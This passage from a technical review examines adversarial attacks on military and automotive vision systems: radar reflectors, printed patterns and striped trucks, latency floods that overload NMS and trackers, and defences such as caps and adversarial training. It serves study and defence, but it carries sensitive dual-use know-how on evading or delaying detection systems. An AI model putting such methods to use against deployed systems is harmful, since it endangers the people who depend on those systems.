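The simulation omits echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, which could weaken the attack. It also ignores cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector, so it may overstate the attack's coverage of angles. The attacker also needs accurate knowledge of the radar and precise positioning, and reflectors at some of the computed positions could obstruct moving parts of the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, so the simulated 69.1% is best treated as a reason to run a field test.

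### RAND's case that the danger is overstated

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, examines the military risk for the US Department of Defense. It concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, mainly because they require a great deal of knowledge and cheaper forms of deception often work as well or better.

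The study uses an invented scenario in which one side searches for a valuable object with cameras, SAR and intercepted communications, and people check whatever the software finds. It assumes that the hiding side must alter physical objects or signals, because anyone who had broken into the computer network could do more damage in other ways than by changing pixels.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps an attack. They trained a simple network to 73% accuracy on small everyday photographs and attacked it digitally with the single-step method. When the attacker did not have the network itself, the researchers trained a substitute from whatever the attacker did know.

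| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| The network and all its parameters | 8 |
| Training data and network design | 10 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim about how much an attacker needs to know. An attacker with no knowledge did only ten points worse, and the RAND researchers say that even 18% accuracy would be enough to disrupt operations. They suggest that a substitute network was easy to train because the photographs were so uniform, and they recommend repeating the test on real systems. Military training data may well be harder to imitate, but the experiment does not measure that.

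The field test supports their conclusion better. A drone filmed a Jeep with and without printed patterns from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), and the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. In edited images, the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they disrupted the boxes the detectors drew around the Jeep at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them. But the detectors were poorly suited to the scene. None had a class for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert images, and one often labelled the unaltered Jeep a building.

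Woo and Lee saw effects from 40 and 60 metres, beyond the 30-metre limit in the other experiment. The two experiments used different cameras, patterns and detectors, and the number of pixels across the pattern matters more than height alone. Both results are consistent with an attack that weakens as the pattern gets smaller in the image. The RAND researchers estimate that an effective pattern might have to be as large as a football field at the much longer distances of real surveillance.

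They also argue that a moving vehicle could not hide for long. Even if an attack succeeded in 99% of frames, a camera at 30 frames a second would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. In a note, they state the calculation's main assumption, that errors in different frames are unrelated. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same pattern from nearly the same angle, so the errors probably come in long runs. In 100 seconds of video, the 30 frames that identify the vehicle could all fall in the one second when the drone flies lowest, leaving the vehicle unidentified for the other 99 seconds. A field test should therefore report the longest unbroken run of failures as well as the share of frames that fail.

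The evidence on simpler methods of deception comes mainly from audio. A program that normally recognised 82% of speakers recognised 70% under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56% with added static, and 32% when the researchers lowered the sampling rate. The crude methods did more damage, but the sophisticated attack was designed to mislead transcription software, and a version aimed at speaker recognition might have done better. The camera tests include no such comparison. For radar, according to the study, transmitters that can insert false echoes could mislead both people and software, so an attacker would have little reason to fool only the software.

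The 2022 study deliberately left out decoys, which make a system report objects that are not there. It also relied on people to check positive detections, which does not catch objects the software has missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the risk could grow as methods improve, and recommend that the department reproduce new attacks to see whether they work in practice. They also propose comparing sensors of different types, since a printed pattern would not fool a radar, but this raises questions about how to combine conflicting results.

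RAND Europe was more pessimistic in *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry published on 29 September. From five scenarios, it concluded that attacks on military AI may give the attacker an advantage and that even a perceived weakness can damage a country's credibility. A government may also struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction, and may blame the wrong party.

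Scenarios cannot show how often an attack would succeed, so this work does not refute the Jeep experiment. Even an attack that rarely works could cause a crisis if officials suspect an attack whenever a classifier fails. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* similarly argues that the weaknesses of military AI are the same in kind as existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow once commanders depend on the AI.

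### The striped trucks

Photographs published in 2026 show Russian military trucks in Ukraine painted with bold black and white stripes. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that experts saw the paint as an attempt to confuse the image-recognition software of Ukrainian drones, which were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Neither that report nor an *Economist* article republished in Spanish by Infobae includes measurements of the paint's effect, such as detection rates for the same truck with and without stripes.

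Neither article offers evidence that anyone computed the stripes from a classifier's gradients. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images in the training data. Someone designing an unfamiliar pattern needs no knowledge of the network, but cannot predict whether the software will call the truck a bus, miss it or recognise it as usual. An optimised pattern instead exploits how a particular network computes its scores. Comparing the paint with random patterns of similar contrast would help to separate the two effects, as it did in the edited images of cars.

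The distinction also affects the remedy. Engineers can photograph striped trucks and add them to the training data, so *The Economist* expects any one pattern's advantage to be temporary. But Humphreys thinks that retraining would take thousands of images, and that the other side could then change the paint. RFE/RL describes a later truck with swirls in place of stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, said that both sides keep adapting and that Ukraine does so faster, but gave no details that would let anyone check this.

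In RAND's simulated radar tests, adding a bright reflection to each vehicle lowered a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, and retraining raised it to 56%. The reflection stayed the same after retraining, so the tests cover only the defender's half of the cycle that Humphreys describes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. Noticing the problem could take much longer, because a system gives no sign when it overlooks a truck.

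A classifier that accepted trucks in any colour scheme might need less retraining, but it could also accept the wrong vehicles. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, warned that a system trained on military buses should not extend the class to school buses. The drones were searching roads that civilians also used. If a requirement measured only how many disguised trucks the software finds, a change could improve the result while putting other drivers in danger. Brave1's spokesman said that a person always authorises a strike, and people can easily see through the stripes. But a person can correct a false label only if the system alerts them to that vehicle.

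### Do small pixel budgets describe real attackers?

The usual research budget for pixel changes fits painted trucks and printed patterns as poorly as it fits stickers. It lets an attacker alter pixels in the sky and on the road, which someone painting a truck cannot do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined the field's threat models and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found many of them unrealistic or contrived.

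The linear classifier from the previous section shows how much a per-pixel limit can miss. Changing all 16,384 pixels by 8/255 shifted its score by about 5.1. An attacker can produce the same shift by changing only about 1,030 pixels, or 6% of the image, by half the full brightness range, because each of those changes shifts the score by 0.005. Each is also about sixteen times the permitted amount, so even a correct proof that no change within 8/255 can alter the class would not cover this attack.

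Even so, small budgets are still a useful minimum test. They are exact, so two laboratories can apply the same one and compare results, and they make mathematical proofs possible. If a classifier fails when pixels change by a single brightness level, as the MSTAR networks did, it has a weakness that can't be seen from its accuracy on clean images, and engineers should know about it before they spend money on field trials. A classifier that passes may still fail against paint, patches or reflectors, which need separate tests.

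A small pixel budget best describes an attacker who can alter the data stream while people watch the same video. Van Lier and colleagues chose a nearly invisible pattern because an operator who noticed the change could stop trusting the detector. The word "minimum" needs some care here, because a small pixel budget is not simply an easier version of a physical attack. A system with a well-protected data stream could fail the pixel test badly without giving an attacker who paints the object any practical advantage.

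## Can an input make the system late instead of wrong?

An altered image can make a system late by causing the detector to report objects that are not there, because some later stages take longer with each object they receive. Researchers have slowed camera systems this way by factors from about 1.1 to over 400. The largest factors come from experiments that used conditions unlike those of a deployed system, such as untrained networks or no limit on the change to each pixel. With trained detectors and the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, most of the measured delay fitted within the system's slack.

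### Which stages slow down

A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one truck, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Clearing the duplicates around one truck takes about one round. If an attacker makes the detector propose $n$ boxes that barely overlap, each round deletes almost nothing, and the number of comparisons approaches $n(n-1)/2$. A hundred boxes need at most 4,950 comparisons, but ten thousand can need about 50 million.

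Tracking also gets slower with more boxes, and the tracker's memory makes this worse. To link new boxes to known objects, a typical tracker scores every pairing of a track with a detection, so $M$ tracks and $N$ detections need $M \times N$ scores. It also keeps each track for $R$ frames after the object was last detected, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van has the same identity on the other side. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *SlowTrack* that if a system accepts at most $N_{\max}$ detections per frame, phantom detections in new places can start new tracks until the tracker holds about $R N_{\max}$ of them. With a 30-frame memory and a limit of 500 detections, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million pairings per frame, even though no frame exceeds the limit.

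A classifier of fixed size does not slow down in this way, because it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image of a given size. Some chips save work by skipping zeros, and an attacker can choose inputs that produce fewer of them, but the effect on image classifiers is small. A study cited in Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks found that energy use rose by at most about 3%. Networks with early exits are more exposed, because they stop computing once their confidence is high enough, and an attacker can keep it low.

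Even a fixed-size classifier can make the system late, because many systems run it once per box. Under the 33 ms budget set out earlier, a fourth object makes the frame late, so three phantom boxes beside one real drone would be enough.

### How much slowdown misses a deadline

A stage can become many times slower without making the whole system late. Suppose a system normally takes time $T$ per frame, one stage accounts for a share $f$ of that time, and an attack makes this stage $A$ times slower. The rest of the system still takes $(1-f)T$, so the new total is

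$$(1-f)T + A f T = T\,[1 + f(A-1)].$$

The frame misses its deadline $D$ when this total exceeds $D$. Solving for $A$ gives the condition in the survey:

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

With $T = 20$ ms, $D = 33$ ms and $f = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $1 + 0.65/0.1 = 7.5$. The stage normally takes 2 ms and there are 13 ms of slack, so it can grow to 15 ms, or 7.5 times its normal length, before the frame is late.

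A defence against wrong labels can make a system easier to delay, because it uses slack that could otherwise absorb an attack of this kind. If the defence adds two forward passes of 4 ms each, $T$ rises to 28 ms and the slack falls to 5 ms. The same 2 ms stage then needs to slow down by a factor of only 3.5 to use up that slack.

The condition assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them. It also does not establish whether an attacker can reach the required factor. Gu and colleagues' Groundswell attack raised the number of NMS candidates from 101 to about 19,000, but lengthened the total time only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. It also left the detector with just 18% of its original detections, so an accuracy test would have caught it. A gentler version preserved 64% of the detections but took 24.0 ms, within the experiment's 30 ms deadline. Neither version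 made the system late while preserving most of its detections.

The detector limits how many candidates an attacker can create. According to the survey, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit found that the YOLOv5 detector passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS, and the newer YOLOv8 at most 8,000. They timed NMS on artificial sets of candidates and concluded that attacks could not exceed budgets of 100 to 500 ms when NMS ran on a GPU. They also found that the attacks did not carry over to other YOLO versions or model sizes. These findings are reassuring for a system with 100 ms to spare, but they do not rule out missed deadlines in one with a 33 ms deadline and 8 ms of slack.

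### What happens when the detector has no NMS

Some recent detectors avoid NMS by learning to give one box per object, and they fill a fixed number of slots whatever the image contains. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this prevents latency attacks and found that the extra work moves to the tracker. Zonghua Gu is the first author of this September paper, the survey and a defence called TrackShield, so much of the evidence here comes from one group.

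The experiment used the detectors YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which have 8,400 slots each, and RT-DETR, which has 300. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and could alter the digital image between camera and detector. For each detector and budget, the researchers computed one universal perturbation from driving video and added it unchanged to 593 held-out frames. They timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin against a 33 ms deadline.

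The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal at every budget. The table shows the effect on the complete pipeline with ByteTrack, a common tracker. Slowdown is the median time under attack divided by the median without it.

| Detector | Budget | Slowdown | 99th-percentile time (ms) | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 8/255 | 1.47 | 10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | 8/255 | 1.18 | 7 | 0% |
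| RT-DETR | 8/255 | 1.09 | 21 | 0% |
| YOLOv10 | 32/255 | 6.90 | 40 | 62% |
| YOLO26 | 32/255 | 3.10 | 19 | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 32/255 | 1.90 | 38 | 26% |

At the larger budget, RT-DETR slowed down less than YOLO26 but missed a quarter of its deadlines, while YOLO26 missed none. RT-DETR is a bigger network and normally takes longer to run, so it had less time to spare before each deadline. A requirement that limited only the slowdown factor would wrongly rank RT-DETR above YOLO26.

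The choice of tracker also affects how many deadlines are missed. Two trackers that spend longer on matching, OC-SORT and DeepOCSORT, also met every deadline at 8/255, but missed 13 to 77% at 16/255, depending on the detector. At 32/255, OC-SORT with YOLOv10 was 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. BoT-SORT has an optional step that corrects for camera movement, which takes a long time however many objects are in view. With that step on, it missed 6 to 70% of deadlines even at 4/255, where the attack added only about 1% to the running time. Most of those misses probably happened because the pipeline was already too slow for a 33 ms deadline.

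A small control suggests that the optimised pattern caused the extra boxes. On six frames, random noise of the same size left YOLOv10 at about 7.5 detections per frame, while the optimised change raised the count to 10.5. Six frames are very few, and the researchers call the result only indicative. Many of the phantoms belonged to classes such as chairs and umbrellas, so a driving system that discarded irrelevant classes before tracking would avoid part of the load, but nobody has tested an attack restricted to cars and pedestrians.

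These results create a problem for anyone who estimates worst-case execution time from ordinary footage, because the tracker's running time depends on what the detector reports, which an attacker can influence. TrackFlood therefore calls it unsafe to treat a bound derived from normal inputs as a constant.

### Why other attacks cause longer delays

*SlowTrack* reports much larger delays. Its attack is planned across frames, starting phantom tracks in one part of the image and bringing them back just before the tracker would delete them. According to the survey, this slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 on average and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4. By the formula above, those averages imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's running time. Ma and colleagues report crashes in about 95% of driving simulator runs according to their abstract, but 70% according to their introduction,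 compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

These figures are not directly comparable to TrackFlood's because *SlowTrack* limits the overall size of the change to an image, while TrackFlood limits the change to each pixel. The hardware and detectors also differ. *SlowTrack* attacked pipelines that accept a limited number of detections per frame, and its phantoms accumulate despite that limit.

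Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, reran a version of the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to about 1,678, and tracker time rose 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. They placed no limit on the change to the image. They also used 220 optimisation steps for each pair of frames, which is probably too many to compute live on similar hardware, whereas TrackFlood's fixed pattern does not have to be computed live.

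In the rerun, the attack also severely reduced tracking accuracy, so this system was both late and wrong. Results varied with the scene. On six of seven street videos, the attack multiplied the number of tracks by 82 to 201. On the seventh, the busiest, the number rose by only a fifth and the pipeline slowed by 6%.

Physical evidence is scarcer. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes projecting patterns into driving scenes, and reports an average latency of 2.5 seconds with about 1,900 tracks.

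Phantom objects can delay a system far more when it sends each one to another neural network. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) built pipelines in which the detector's label determines the next step. In a wildlife pipeline, only boxes labelled "elephant" go on to a detailed classifier. Their attack selected this slow route and produced nearly 1,300 phantom elephants per image. Processing time rose from 21 ms to 8.8 seconds, a factor of 419, with a perturbation budget of about 10/255. SlowTrack's method, which does not choose a route, slowed the same pipeline by a factor of 9.

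The figure of 419 is a poor guide to deployed systems, because the five main pipelines used networks with untrained weights. Li and colleagues also built a traffic-monitoring system from trained networks, and the attack cut its output from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. But even without an attack, that system took 1.7 seconds per image, far longer than a 33 ms deadline allows. Attacks they computed on a different detector were weaker, slowing the main pipelines by a factor of 19 at most.

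Their results also show why a timing requirement should be set in milliseconds, not operation counts. In the untrained traffic pipeline, phantom cars multiplied the number of operations by 983 and the running time by 87. Phantom people multiplied operations by only 336 but running time by 305, because the system handled them as many small jobs, largely one after another. A tester who looked for the highest operation count would have missed the slowest case. In a smart-home pipeline that ends in a large language model, operations grew 870-fold while running time only doubled, because the language model already took most of the time.

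### Limiting the work

The most direct defence is a cap on the number of objects that a stage may process. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work entering a stage from caps on the results leaving it. The maximum-detections setting in popular YOLO software caps results. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it from 300 to 10, the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. This protects the tracker from receiving too many boxes in any one frame, but it does not protect NMS, because the software applies the limit after NMS has finished its comparisons. Protecting NMS requires a limit on the candidates that enter it.

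A cap on detections per frame that is low enough to restore normal speed may also discard real objects. TrackFlood tested a cap between the detector and the tracker that kept only the most confident detections in each frame. It measured how many detections from unaltered frames survived the cap and how much the 8/255 attack still slowed the pipeline.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Normal detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
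|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

Discarding 58% of detections to avoid an 8% slowdown is a bad trade, especially since the uncapped pipeline missed no deadlines at this budget. A cap near the normal maximum has little downside and could still help against a much larger flood, but the researchers did not test it at 32/255. They also counted detections without checking which were correct or important, so a discarded box might be a duplicate, a false alarm or a distant cyclist.

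TrackShield puts its caps inside the tracker, where the phantoms accumulate. Before each of ByteTrack's three rounds of matching, it limits the number of tracks and detections, with caps based on the 99th percentile of the counts in normal video. On the main test video, this allowed at most 564 pairings per frame, whatever the attacker did. A separate monitor checks for unusual counts, and if at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, the system also deletes tracks that are new or poorly supported.

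| Condition | Average time in tracker (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| Attack, caps and deletion | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The researchers used a 50 ms deadline because the pipeline already took longer than 33 ms without an attack. The proof for the caps covers only the number of pairings. Tracks that the caps exclude from matching stay in memory and still take time to update and sort. Their number kept growing throughout the test, so with caps alone, a longer attack would probably have caused longer delays.

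Deleting tracks solves that problem but also discards real objects, because TrackShield removes every new track while the alarm lasts. In one replay, the alarm was on for 341 of 400 frames, and the system deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in them. It would not have tracked a pedestrian who stepped into the road during those frames. Under attack, the defended system held 1.8 tracks on average, compared with 20.5 in normal operation, so it met its deadlines partly by tracking very few objects. On the busy video where the attack barely caused a delay, the defence still cut the average to 4 tracks, from a normal 41.5. Gu and colleagues say they aimed to keep the tracker responsive, not to restore its accuracy.

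The defence has a modest effect on normal operation, adding about 1 ms per frame and lowering a standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. It does not protect work that happens before the caps. The survey describes a test with a tracker that also compares objects by appearance, running a neural network on each detection. Even with TrackShield, tracking took 10.94 seconds under attack, of which the appearance network took 10.85. A cap between the detector and the tracker would limit that work, so the two kinds of cap complement each other.

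Limits elsewhere can turn a delay into lost data. When Li and colleagues limited the queues between networks in their trained traffic system, it recovered its speed only by dropping 96.7% of detections. Doubling the confidence threshold to 0.5 removed 40% of the licence-plate work, but output rose only to 0.009 images a second, because the attack produces high-confidence phantom detections. A time-out has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can trigger it at will can stop the system from answering.

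### Training the detector to report fewer phantoms

Adversarial training, or training a network on attacked images, can reduce the number of phantom boxes a detector produces without adding work at run time. The survey summarises a hardware-aware version, *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how many boxes a particular device can process in time and trains the detector to keep phantom boxes in the background below that number. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. If the device handles one frame at a time, the time per frame fell from about 77 to 23 ms, which meets a 33 ms deadline.

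Unlike a cap, training provides no guarantee against attacks that it didn't cover. It also doesn't help when a scene really contains many objects. It would make sense to combine training with a cap set slightly above the largest number of objects the system should handle, so that the cap rarely discards anything in normal use.

All of these defences lack convincing tests against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. The TrackShield experiments reused images optimised against the undefended system. TrackFlood acknowledges that an attacker who knew the cap could try to give phantoms higher confidence than real objects. The system would then finish on time, but the cap would admit the phantoms and discard the pedestrian. An attacker might also stay just below the cap at every stage and still make the total processing time too long.

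The survey found one adaptive test of defences against this kind of attack. The tested system classifies easy images on the device and sends uncertain ones to a shared server. Twelve simple ways of cleaning the image, including JPEG compression and added noise, all failed once the attacker took them into account, and the device again sent at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the server.

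## How much robustness can training provide without slowing the classifier?

Training a network on attacked images can greatly raise its robust accuracy without adding any computation when the classifier runs. On MSTAR radar images, such training raised ResNet18's accuracy from 7% to about 85% under PGD attacks with changes of one brightness level. A system with a deadline may still find it harder to meet, because the most robust networks tend to be large and slow. Engineers can shrink these networks but risk losing some robustness. The protection also weakens quickly against attacks larger than those used in training, or of a different kind.

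### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each image that an attacker could produce within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the altered image $x'$ with the highest loss, changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images.

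Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with PGD, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues did for their SAR classifiers. In each training step, the computer holds the network's parameters fixed and runs ten steps of PGD on each image in a batch, moving pixels by 2/255 at a time and never further than 8/255 from their original values. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the adjusted network.

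Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a training step of this kind takes roughly eleven times as long as an ordinary one. The extra time is only needed before deployment, because the finished classifier has the same layers and performs the same multiplications as an ordinarily trained one.

An attacker can lower the score of the linear truck classifier from earlier by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights, so training reduces the worst-case loss partly by shrinking weights. Suppose one pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than the midpoint in images of trucks and 0.02 darker in images of bulldozers. A weight of size $w$ on that pixel adds $0.02w$ to the correct score on average but lets an attacker with a budget of 8/255 subtract $0.031w$, so the classifier does better in the worst case if it ignores the pixel. Thousands of such pixels might together separate trucks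 from bulldozers very well in unaltered images, and ignoring them lowers clean accuracy.

### Scores on public benchmarks

Researchers usually compare robust networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two self-tuning forms of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended networks, they often found the published accuracy over ten points too high.

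The table gives the best AutoAttack scores on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, as compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
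| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

All three networks date from 2024, and the leaderboard had nothing newer when Bunzel compiled these figures in July 2026. The CIFAR-10 score is a large improvement on the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, especially since they tested against only PGD, but the best listed network still fails on about a quarter of the images. The ImageNet score is higher than the CIFAR-100 score, but it was measured with half the perturbation budget, so it does not show that robustness is easier to achieve on ImageNet.

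Bunzel's main interest is comparing robust networks with the same networks after ordinary training, which robustness papers usually don't do. Where a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the ordinary figures come from other people's experiments with different training recipes. Some of the ordinary ImageNet figures use an older recipe although a better one exists, and some of the robust networks had extra training data. Both probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

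Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy less on radar images. Chen and colleagues further trained their five ordinary MSTAR networks on PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same. On the ship images, it fell slightly for A-ConvNet and the VGG networks but rose for the ResNets. The researchers suggest that the attacked images worked as additional training data and reduced overfitting. But their budget was an eighth of the one used for CIFAR-10, and MSTAR is an easy test. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained at 8/255 and obtained clean accuracies of 92 to 98% on MSTAR, but they did not report clean accuracy for the same networks after ordinary training, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost at that budget.

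### Why robust networks tend to be large

Robust accuracy depends on network size much more than clean accuracy does. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the same adversarial training typically makes large, carefully designed networks substantially more robust than compact ones. The CIFAR-10 leader in the table has 94 layers. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an 18-layer network, trained with an established method, AWP, at 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% under AutoAttack. Size explains only part of the 25-point gap in robust accuracy between these two networks, because their training also differed.

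A larger network takes longer to process each frame. Doubling the number of channels (the feature maps that a layer computes) throughout a network roughly quadruples the multiplications, because most layers then have twice as many inputs and outputs. If running time grew in proportion, the 4 ms classifier in the 33 ms budget would need 16 ms, and the frame would be 3.7 ms late even with only one object in view.

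Better training can add some robustness without a larger network. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a narrow network and adds channels during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the finished network classified 56.94% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.70% for a standard ResNet-18 that needs almost the same computation. A version that ended with exactly the standard ResNet-18 design reached 56.52%, so nearly all of the gain came from the training. Part of that gain may come from a technique the method also uses to stabilise training. 20-step PGD is also an easier test than AutoAttack.

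Adversarial distillation trains a small network to imitate a large robust one. Engineers can also compress the large network itself.

### Pruning and 8-bit arithmetic

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Setting individual weights to zero saves memory, but many chips still multiply by the zeros. Structured pruning instead removes whole channels, which leaves a smaller ordinary network.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, and a common conversion replaces each weight $w$ with an 8-bit integer:

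$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

If the weights in a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the scale $s$ might be 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 31, which represents 0.1220. 8-bit integers take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers, and many chips multiply them much faster.

These small errors can lower accuracy even without an attack. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) reports that 8-bit conversion lowered one network's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%, while two others lost only one or two points. Tests on ordinary images can also miss the damage. In *Recti-Q* (2026), a group of image classifiers lost less than one point on standard ImageNet photographs after their weights were converted to 4 bits, but one of them lost 5.62 points on photographs with severely altered contrast.

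Pruning poses a similar risk to robust accuracy. A channel may contribute little to classifying clean images but help keep the predicted class stable under attack. Engineers may remove such a channel if they choose what to prune by clean accuracy alone.

Quantisation can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The attack then fails even though damaging inputs still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Testers can avoid it by attacking a simulated version of the network that rounds the numbers but ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

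Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, used simulations of this kind on networks that classify electrical brain signals. One design had 22 to 24% accuracy under PGD in all four versions tested: full precision, half the weights pruned, and two forms of 8-bit conversion. Compression therefore made little difference to this network's robustness. When they ran one of the 8-bit forms on real deployment software, its predictions matched the simulation in 95 to 98% of cases. The same procedure would work for radar images, although they are very different from brain signals.

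### ARMOR, from robust training to a chip

Wickramasinghe and colleagues combined all of these steps in ARMOR, their system for SAR classifiers. It starts with the adversarial training described above, then prunes one channel at a time. For each remaining channel, it computes a priority

$$P = \frac{g}{S + c},$$

where $g$ is the predicted saving in time or another hardware cost, $S$ is an estimate of how much the network relies on the channel, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A channel that saves 0.02 ms and has $S = 0.1$ gets a priority of about 0.2. One that saves only 0.01 ms but has $S = 0.01$ gets about 1, so it goes first.

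After each removal, the system measures accuracy under 20-step PGD on a small set of images. It stops pruning when robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, or 3.8 points for a network that started at 75.42%. It then adversarially trains the pruned network for ten more epochs and converts it to 8-bit numbers. Finally, it generates an FPGA design with computing units matched to the remaining channels.

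The predicted savings come from a formula for the chip's clock cycles, which was accurate to within 2.5% for the main type of layer. At the same latency, networks pruned with these predictions were almost always more robust than networks pruned by $S$ alone.

The MSTAR results for AlexNet, an older and fairly simple design, show the effect of each step. The times are for one image on a workstation GPU and on a large FPGA.

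| AlexNet version | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Size (MB) | GPU (ms) | FPGA (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.29 | 75.42 | 228.12 | 1.078 | Not reported |
| Pruned | 92.49 | 73.94 | 50.00 | 0.981 | Not reported |
| 8-bit | 92.08 | 74.72 | 57.03 | 0.405 | 0.984 |
| Pruned and 8-bit | 92.41 | 73.11 | 12.50 | 0.395 | 0.219 |

The compressed network is 18 times smaller than the original and misclassifies about 56 more of the 2,425 test images under attack. Latency fell by a factor of 4.9 between the original network on the GPU and the compressed one on the FPGA. Compression alone made the network 2.7 times faster on the GPU, which accounts for more than half of the improvement, and moving the compressed network to the FPGA made it another 1.8 times faster.

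Pruning barely improved speed on the GPU, whose software handles irregular numbers of channels inefficiently. On the FPGA, it made the 8-bit network 4.5 times faster.

Saving 0.86 ms matters little when a frame contains one object. With ten objects classified one after another, the total falls from 10.8 to 2.2 ms, and this 8.6 ms saving exceeds the 8.3 ms of slack in the earlier budget.

The gains matter more on the small FPGA used to represent satellite hardware, where the full version of Attn-CNN, a more accurate design, is too slow for the 33 ms budget. The table compares unpruned 8-bit networks with 8-bit networks pruned for the shortest latency.

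| Network on the small FPGA | Time (ms) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, full | 17.38 | 97.53 | 75.71 |
| Attn-CNN, pruned | 3.33 | 97.15 | 70.76 |
| AlexNet, full | 2.55 | 92.02 | 74.72 |
| AlexNet, pruned | 0.49 | 91.63 | 71.59 |

Attn-CNN takes 3.33 ms, within the 4 ms budgeted for classification. Its clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points and its robust accuracy by 5, so a test on unaltered images would have missed nearly all of the damage. The loss in robust accuracy also exceeds the 5% tolerance. The system checks that tolerance during pruning, before the last round of training and the 8-bit conversion, so the finished network can still exceed it. A less aggressive version took 5.00 ms and kept 73.77%.

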